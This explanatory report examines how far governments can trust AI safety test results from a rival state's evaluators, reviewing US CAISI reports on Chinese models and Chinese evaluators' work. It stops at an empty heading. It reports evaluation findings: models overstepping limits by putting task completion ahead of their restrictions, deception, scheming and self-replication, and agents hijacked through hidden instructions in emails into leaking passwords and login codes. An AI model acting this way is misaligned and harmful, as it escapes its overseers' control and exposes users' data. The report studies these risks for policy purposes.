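# Credibility of AI Safety Test Results from a Rival State's Evaluators

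## What does a government need to believe before it relies on a rival's AI test?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it will refuse to do, or how it behaves. Developers evaluate their own models and publish the scores as self-reported results. Since 2023, governments have also run evaluations through state evaluators, which are bodies that belong to a government or that a government funds or directs. The United States and China, whose companies build the most powerful models, both have state evaluators. Each government must judge findings from the other's evaluators, usually without having watched the tests.

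Suppose a ministry in one country receives a two-page statement from an AI testing institute in a rival country. The institute's staff write that a company there will release a new model next week. They have tested whether it helps with biological weapons and cyberattacks, found no serious danger, and consider it safe to release. Banks and hospitals in the ministry's country will be exposed to any misuse of the model from the day it is released. The officials can warn the banks, ask for a delay, try to block the service, or do nothing.

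A claim that a model is "safe to release" could rest on any of three kinds of test. Capability tests measure what the model can do when testers try hard to make it succeed. For example, testers might give it a practice computer network with known weaknesses and count how many it exploits. Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and monitors stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. Testers ask for such help, first plainly and then with tricks, and record how often they get it. Behaviour tests examine what the model does when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it deceives its user or steps outside the limits of its assignment.

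Good results on one measurement do not carry over to the others. "No serious danger" may mean that the model could not help to build a weapon, or that it could but refused. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can test it only with the developer's permission or through its paid service, so a reliable refusal may be enough protection. Refusal is much weaker protection for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and retrain it to stop refusing. The ministry would need to know which kind of model was tested before it could interpret the institute's statement.

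### Six links between the test and the decision

Even a precise statement supports the ministry's decision only if six further things are true.

The first belief is that the evaluators tested the same model that the company releases. Developers keep adjusting a model until the last days before release, and they change its filters and tools afterwards. With pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its release, the developer usually chooses which version the testers see. Even if nobody is deceitful, a test of the April version is only weak evidence about the June one.

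The questions must also measure the danger. A multiple-choice virology exam shows that a model knows virology, but not that it could guide a beginner through laboratory work. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, inflates scores. This makes a model look more dangerous than it is on an exam of dangerous knowledge, but makes its safeguards look stronger than they are on a test of refusals, because the model has practised on those exact requests. Evaluators guard against contamination with a held-out test set, which is a set of questions they keep from the public so that models cannot have been trained on them, but this means the ministry cannot read the questions either.

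Test results also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A low score can come from a weak model or a half-hearted attempt, and the score alone doesn't show which. A transcript of one successful break-in to the practice network is enough to show that the model can do it, but if the model never broke in, the testers have learned only that their own attempts failed. The ministry is reporting that the model never broke in, so the value of its statement depends heavily on how hard the institute tried.

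The remaining links concern scoring and reporting. Scoring must be correct. A person, or often another AI model, has to decide whether an answer counts as dangerous help, and a lenient grader can make a worrying model look reassuring. The institute must also have reported all its results. If it ran ten tests and described only the eight that went well, its statement could mislead even if every number in it were accurate. Finally, the report must reach the reader unaltered after passing through the testers' superiors and perhaps a foreign ministry.

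Some invented figures show how quickly modest doubts add up. If the ministry's analysts think each of the six links is 90% likely to hold, and treat the links as independent, the whole chain has a probability of 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. To be 90% sure of the chain, they would need to be about 98% sure of every link. Independence is a poor assumption about a rival, though, because an institute under orders to protect a national company might fail at several links together, while a free one might pass at all of them. With 90% for each link and no assumption about how the failures coincide, the chain's probability can lie anywhere between 40% and 90%. It reaches 90% only if the failures all come together, and the result then depends almost entirely on one political judgement, whether the institute is free to report what it finds. A broken link would leave the ministry knowing only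 what it knew before the statement arrived, and would not mean that the model is dangerous.

How much of this a reader can check without the rival's help depends mostly on whether the model is open-weight.

| Link | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases the model that the institute tested | Largely: rerun some tests on the public file and compare | No, unless the developer helps |
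| The questions measure the danger | Only if the institute shares them | Only if the institute shares them |
| Elicitation was strong enough | Partly: others can try harder, and one success refutes a "cannot" | Partly, after release, through the paid service and with its safeguards on |
| Scoring was correct | Yes, if the institute shares the model's answers | Yes, if the institute shares the model's answers |
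| The institute reported all results | No, unless it published its test plan beforehand | No, unless it published its test plan beforehand |
| Nobody altered the report | Yes, if the testers published a commitment | Yes, if the testers published a commitment |

A commitment is a short code computed from a file and published in advance, which later proves that the file was not changed. It takes little effort and settles the last link almost completely, but it does not show that the report is true. Replication, in which a party that did not produce the first result repeats the test, establishes far more. It cannot reveal what an institute left out, but a ministry that can run its own tests has less need to know. For closed models, a possible technical substitute is the trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs a program and signs a statement of what it ran. In principle,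 that statement could tie a score to a particular model without giving anyone the model.

### Vouching for one's own models, and judging the other side's

The cases so far involve a rival institute vouching for a model from its own country. Its judgement of a model from the reader's country raises a different problem of trust, and treating the two as the same problem causes much confusion.

When a rival state's institute reports that its own country's model is safe, the government reading the report worries that it understates a danger. The institute is claiming that the model cannot or will not do something, and weak elicitation can make that appear true when it is false. The institute may also have had privileged access to the model, while the government has had none and so has little to check the claim against before release. When the institute tests a model from the government's own country,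 the worry is that it exaggerates a danger, perhaps to benefit the rival's industry. In this case, the institute more often claims that the model did something bad, which a few transcripts can document. The government can also check this claim more easily, because the developer is subject to its laws and can repeat the test on its own servers.

Chinese officials have the same grounds to doubt an American institute's clearance of an American model as American officials have to doubt a Chinese clearance of a Chinese one. A country choosing between American and Chinese models is often worst placed to sort out accusations, because it owns neither and may lack the staff to test them. This is part of the appeal of a third-country tester, an evaluator based outside both rival states.

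Six organisations come up repeatedly on these questions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests American models under agreements with their developers and has published assessments of Chinese ones. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests leading models, in some cases before release. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing Chinese research bodies, represents China among similar institutes abroad. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, both builds and tests models. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, publishes risk assessments of models and works on international cooperation.

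### The US-China dialogue of 2026

In 2026 the two governments began to discuss testing itself. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that he doubted the two sides would be having such discussions if China were ahead, and that he spoke of putting in "US best practices, US values" and rolling them out to the world. An official in Beijing could fairly conclude that a common testing standard would be an American one.

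The May talks set up nothing formal. On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent announced that an AI dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed a first dialogue and placed it under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials led the talks, with He Lifeng and Bessent as chairs, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At the Washington summit that followed, Trump and President Xi Jinping endorsed both the dialogue and the notification system. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another meeting by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree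 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would tell the other.

Governments need less trust to use an incident channel than to rely on a rival's safety test. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, observed in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the channel requires both sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. That seems right, but the reason doesn't extend to test results. A government that reports an accident is admitting something awkward, which gives the other side some reason to believe it. That reason is missing when a government certifies its own company's model as safe. In the same article, Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore,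 noted that the arrangement leaves out the private sector. This gap is serious for testing because the companies hold the models.

Bessent put testing on the public agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the prepared text that day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). In the text, Bessent said the US and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", a sentence Reuters quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

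The sentence commits the two governments to exchange methods, but not to share results or act on each other's findings. Shared methods would still help with three of the six links. The ministry in the opening case would better understand what the institute's questions measured, how hard its staff had tried and how they had scored the answers. It would not learn whether they had tested the right model, left out bad results or sent an altered report.

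Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of the two-day Asia-Pacific summit (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the state news agency's account in Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told reporters that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what minimal meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). In his summit remarks he also rejected "globalist regulation" of AI. The September incident channel was still unfinished. Its details were expected within days, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping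 aos EUA para manter a IA*.

The most definite outcome was an agreement between the presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, after returning to the United States, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. No written statement from the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how compliance would be monitored. The public evidence for the agreement is therefore one participant's spoken account, which is weaker than the ministry's two-page statement. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and described the American laboratories'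 lead as the best defence against them, according to a Reuters report carried in UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. He also leads the American side of the dialogue in which the two countries are to exchange information on testing.

Neither leader's reported remarks in Shenzhen dealt with pre-release tests. In a Caixin commentary on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. UDN reported that the governments had by then agreed to hold the next session on 27 November, after several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. No public report confirms that the session took place.

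## What has the US state evaluator reported about Chinese models?

Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" in November 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used the same word in September 2025 when he introduced CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models. At least four more evaluations have followed. A Chinese official deciding how far to trust American testing would start with these reports.

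### The centre and its instructions

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Congress has never given the centre a permanent legal basis, so the administration of the day largely decides its name, leadership and instructions. Three directors had left by July 2026, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. One of them, Collin Burns, had served four days when the administration pushed him out over his ties to the American developer Anthropic.

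America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, directed CAISI to study China's frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, and to publish evaluations of them, including how closely their answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists further duties, among them comparing "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and tracking the adoption of foreign AI. All five reports appeared under the name CAISI, but the centre has since changed its name again, to match Trump's preferred term for the technology. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

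By May 2026 the centre had also completed more than 40 evaluations under its voluntary agreements with American developers, some of them on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The next month the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing capability reports on leading models, according to Hsiao's (2026) *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Two more reports on Chinese models came out in July, so any such order evidently did not cover those. If it does cover American models, the public will get full reports on Chinese models and see American ones mainly as points of comparison.

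### Five reports in ten months

The first report, of 30 September 2025, covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, an update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks.

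CAISI found much wider gaps in security. In agent hijacking, an attacker diverts an AI agent from its user's task by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often as those running on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated offices, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. With one common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

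The political test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models. CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

In December, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It described the model as the most capable from any Chinese developer at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. CAISI's scores for the model are somewhat better than that description suggests. The model scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a hacking test, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, and 93.1% on one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5. On political questions, it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking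 points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions to this test since September and warned readers not to compare the new scores with the earlier ones.

The best-known figure in the series comes from the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, in which CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. To combine nine benchmarks into one score per model, CAISI used item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescaled the abilities so that 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model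 in the comparison, scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

By July the leading Chinese open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as "probably the most capable open-weight AI model when it was released". It matched GPT-5.2, an American model six months older, in general ability, and Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking ability. The "probably" is warranted because GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro on six of the eight benchmarks for which CAISI gave both scores, mostly by one or two percentage points, and lost on the other two.

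GLM-5.2's safety results were mixed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none of them worked. When it used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI noted that the biology test measured willingness and detail, not accuracy, so a long, confident answer would count against the model even if it was wrong.

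CAISI published the latest report found, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, jointly with UK AISI on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The two institutes gave the model 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and scored how far it could exploit them. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest American models reached on about 20 of them. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying.

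The institutes cautioned that they had run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, that they had based its overall hacking score on a single benchmark, and that the practice network had no defenders. They did not explain why GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the exploit benchmark in this evaluation but 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier.

### Tone, scope and method

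Lutnick's statement at the head of the first release reads like a campaign speech. He called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", declared that "American AI dominates", and said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the label, reporting near the top that the Americans were describing Chinese models as "adversary AI".

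CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment without a minister's statement, under a title without a verdict, and began its findings with the model's strength. CAISI had already dropped the ministerial language from its reports by December 2025, with the report on Kimi K2 Thinking. Outside the reports, Lutnick reportedly still presented the Kimi K3 results as proof of American dominance.

The selection of tests changed as well:

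| Report | Capability | Hijacking | Misuse and jailbreaks | Political narratives | Cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
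| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Hacking only | No | Refusals during hacking tasks | No | No | No |

None of the three 2026 reports includes a political score, even though the Action Plan calls for one. Leaving out the most political test explains some of their milder tone, but not all of it, because CAISI brought back the hijacking test for GLM-5.2 and reported a good result, whereas DeepSeek's had been very poor.

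CAISI's methods became more careful, or at least it disclosed more of them on the pages most people read. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's self-reported results to check that it had set up V4 Pro properly. It did the same with two of Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2, and also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, which raised the model's scores by 5 to 10%. An evaluator that wanted a low score could have left the prompt out without many readers noticing.

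The evaluator changed its tone first and its methods later. The models also improved over those ten months, so a fair evaluator would have written more favorably about GLM-5.2 than about R1 regardless of its instructions.

### The objections, and what the reports can answer

The harshest published criticism of the first report came from Eric Hartford, a developer who makes uncensored AI models and so has a stake in the matter. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He pointed out that it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data, and that anyone can download DeepSeek's models, run them on a private computer and monitor the network to confirm that they send nothing out.

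He is right about the evidence. NIST's summary lists no backdoor among its findings, and a reader who inferred one from Lutnick's word "dangerous" was misled. But the network check has no bearing on the hijacking result. A model that makes no network connections of its own can still obey a stranger's message and send off a password once its owner gives it access to email. That danger comes from how easily attackers can fool the model, and would exist even if DeepSeek were entirely honest.

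Hartford also accused NIST of conflating DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, with the downloadable models, which don't. The 2025 release does make the two easy to confuse, because it puts download figures beside national security warnings without separating the two kinds of use. CAISI was clearer in the GLM-5.2 assessment, where it wrote that it had downloaded the model and run it on its own servers, and that tests through Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

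Hartford was partly right that NIST had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. One of the four American models it tested, gpt-oss, is open-weight, but the release gives no separate hijacking or jailbreak rate for it, so readers can't tell whether the weakness is one of Chinese models or of open ones. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, resisted every public hijacking attack, so the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek is not common to all Chinese models or all open ones. Hartford's suggestion that DeepSeek had simply spent less on safety training fits that evidence better than an explanation based on its nationality.

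The reports don't address another of his points. CAISI measured how often Chinese and American models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, but it published no test of whether any model repeats the US government's. The omission follows from CAISI's mandate, which covers only adversaries' influence. The Chinese government, or a government choosing between Chinese and American models, would want both tests. The results on Chinese narratives may be sound and support a claim about censorship in Chinese models, but they can't show that American models are neutral.

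Critics of both the 2025 report and the V4 Pro evaluation objected to private test questions. An article on the Russian site Takoe Kino argued that nobody could reproduce the V4 Pro results, because two of the nine benchmarks were closed and the gap was widest on those two. It cited CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro about 32%. But the two benchmarks CAISI named as held out were a set of abstract puzzles and its own software engineering test, and in July it described CTF-Archive as public. The hacking benchmark had the widest gap of all, at about 39 points, compared with 33 and 34 points on the two held-out tests.

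A better objection to the 32% figure is that it is an estimate, as CAISI noted. CAISI calculated it from a subset of the tasks, using the same statistical model that produced the overall ranking. The widest gap in the table therefore depends partly on that model's assumptions.

CAISI responded to the suspicion of cherry-picking by saying it had "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" before seeing results. The evaluation cites no list published beforehand, so readers have to take the centre's word for it. A published commitment code would have settled the question. Secrecy is also a bigger problem for the safety results than for the capability results, because most of the benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's capability scores are public, while the hijacking scenarios, the 30 malicious hacking requests and the biology questions are all private.

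The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and read the V4 Pro evaluation as showing a widening gap, whereas an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. The chart may give that impression, but CAISI's text doesn't say so. It puts the usual American lead at roughly eight months, and in July the centre matched GLM-5.2 with an American model only six months older. Because the two reports used somewhat different benchmarks, the two-month difference is weak evidence that the gap is narrowing, and it doesn't suggest that the gap is widening.

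Hartford thought motive explained everything else. He saw industrial policy behind the 2025 report, and Lutnick's statement makes that hard to deny. But some of the later findings are hard to reconcile with a plan to protect American companies. In 2025 CAISI had reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's performance for 35% less. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) showed that this comparison depended on choosing GPT-5 mini. But in May 2026 CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and it later reported that the best open-weight model was probably Chinese.

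Such admissions deserve some credit, but less than they first seem to, because people in Washington can use a strong Chinese model to argue for restrictions and a weak one to argue for buying American. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited the growing capability of Chinese models as a reason their risks were increasing, and added that their behaviour could differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A reader who accepts that last point can treat a bad test result as proof of danger and still conclude from a good one that the test missed something.

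In September 2026 the Chinese journal Wenhua Zongheng published a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The journal's editors warned that the "security threats" in such work served to lobby the US government into suppressing China. Their warning was about the think tank, not CAISI, whose GLM-5.2 assessment contains no policy recommendations. But the think tank wanted the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. CAISI took 22 days to finish its work on GLM-5.2. The two institutes had a week for Kimi K3 and published only a preliminary assessment of its hacking ability. A three-day deadline would leave even less time for testing and give Beijing better grounds for doubt than it has now.

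## What do Chinese evaluators publish, and about whom?

CAISI names the Chinese models it tests and publishes its conclusions on a government website. No single Chinese body does the same for American models, or even for Chinese ones. Several Chinese organisations share the work, some closer to the state than others, and much of what they publish is about Chinese models.

### The organisations and their ties to the state

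CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, but it runs no tests. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it advises the government in addition to its work abroad. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They say the government supports them, which Singer and colleagues consider credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. A later article by the same three people, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* in AI Frontiers, added that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own.

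Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation that Beijing was promoting would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it organised a closed-door evening on evaluation and standards during Shanghai's World AI Conference, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). But a foreign government that wants test results has to get them from CnAISDA's members or from testers outside it.

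| Organisation | Tie to the state | Models in its published tests | Does it name them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Claims government support; exact tie unclear | None | Runs no tests |
| CAICT | Institute under the industry ministry | Chinese | Seldom beside a result |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed | Chinese, American and French | Yes |
| Concordia AI | Independent | Chinese and Western | Yes |

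Concordia has the weakest ties to the state, but it wrote a framework for managing AI risks with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that then used the framework in its own tests. Two Chinese sources that reach similar conclusions may therefore share assumptions.

### Ratings of Chinese models

CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and recruits participants through an industry alliance. In July 2025 it published ratings of 15 Chinese models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four GLM models from Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as "controllable" risk, the mildest grade, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter, ChinAI.

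An institute under the ministry responsible for the industry gave 11 of the 15 models one of its two worst grades. But the ratings concern models as programming tools, so they don't cover biological weapons or whether a model might escape control. The counts also don't show which company made the two high-risk models.

Ding found that CAICT had anonymised most of its results. In one case, the institute reported that the rate of harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) rose 200% when testers tried to lure it into misbehaving. That figure alone could describe a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%, and outsiders cannot repeat the test to find out which because the institute did not name the model.

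CAICT did name DeepSeek R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories and called this a new type of content security risk. "Sensitive" doesn't necessarily mean dangerous, because Chinese bodies test for output that the government thinks damages the national image as well as for advice on making dangerous chemicals, as Singer and colleagues noted. HRIC's *digital rights report july 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites research showing that Chinese AI safety standards treat departures from party-approved narratives as a security risk. CAISI's political test counts agreement with those narratives against a model. CAISI could therefore mark down an answer about Chinese history that a Chinese evaluator would approve, and neither score would help a bank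 worried about hacking.

For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results. The programme covers products ranging from coding models to AI smartphones. Registration is voluntary, so companies can submit their best product and leave out a weaker one. If CAICT again withholds the names behind its worst results, buyers will see certificates for the products that passed without learning which ones failed.

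Some results go unnoticed even after publication. Ding concluded that CAICT's benchmark was shrinking and focused largely on hallucinations (facts that a model invents), but he later wrote that he had been wrong because he had missed the detailed tests of coding models. He translates Chinese writing on AI for a regular newsletter, so officials abroad who rely on occasional summaries have probably missed more.

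Fangcun AI, a private Chinese company, has been more open about names. In November 2026, Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* described its assessment of DeepSeek 4.1. Fangcun found large improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, but also cases in which the model put finishing its task ahead of the restrictions on it. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, softened the finding by saying that the test did not mean his company had identified safety problems specific to DeepSeek. He may have been right, since other companies' models show similar behaviour, but an assessment of one model can't show whether a problem is specific to it.

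### Chinese and American models in the same tests

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published the most detailed comparison by a state-backed Chinese body. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports tests of 18 named models, of which eight were Chinese, nine American and one French. All the Chinese models came from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

The researchers drew a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark intolerable danger. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone and fit for routine release with continued monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger protections and a controlled release, and developers should suspend the development or release of any model in the red zone. No model reached the red zone in any area.

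| Risk area | Where the laboratory placed the models |
|---|---|
| Hacking | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication (copying itself to other machines) | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most |
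| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

These placements depend on where the laboratory and Concordia drew the lines. The researchers wrote that their biological and chemical results needed detailed threat modelling to support stronger claims. They also warned that newer models were scoring gradually worse on safety in hacking, persuasion and collusion.

The laboratory published general ability scores for each model, and the American models led on the tests closest to independent work. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants that use tools, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 50.3. On problems from a programming olympiad, they scored 62.9 and 47.9. The laboratory also used Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute, for its risk tests, which makes them easier for a foreign institute to rerun. It ran its standard benchmarks at default settings,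 which treats the models alike but may not show the best each can do.

In February, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the work under the same title, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They covered 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, and increased the number of Chinese companies to six. In a sealed practice environment, the models quickly solved easy and moderately hard hacking challenges but consistently failed those that required long planning. By July, however, Kimi K3 had completed the long simulated network attack set by CAISI and its British counterpart.

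Liu and colleagues also found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects if as little as 1 to 5% of its training data was flawed. One of their proposed remedies cut the effect of manipulative persuasion on a model's opinions by up to 62%. But they did not retest biological and chemical risks, where the laboratory had been least sure of its results. They no longer assign zones in their overview table, and they don't state in the abstract where any model stands relative to the red lines. Governments that used the 2025 zones as a guide therefore have no simple way to see whether the risks have changed.

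Concordia compares more developers and does so more often. Its first quarterly report, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia scored the models for capability and safety and gave them a risk index in each of four areas: hacking, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. Within a year, the highest index any model had reached rose by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risk, 17% for chemical risk and 50% for loss of control.

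OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in all four areas. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then fell in the three areas other than loss of control, while Tencent's Hunyuan models showed a steep rise in biological risk. Among American models, xAI's Grok family showed a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk. Concordia also tested 31 jailbreak methods, and only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 (higher scores mean stronger safeguards).

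Later issues reported different trends. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the headline of the report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Concordia launched a second version of its monitoring platform on 19 July. The headline of its 12 August update, the latest found, was that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. An increase that large, so soon after a new version, may come partly from a change of method rather than from the models. It can't safely be compared with the 2025 percentages unless Concordia has recalculated the older scores.

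Chinese officials worry most about American models that the laboratory has not covered. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Neither model is on the laboratory's lists, so readers cannot use its work to check his warning.

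### Do Chinese bodies go easy on Chinese models?

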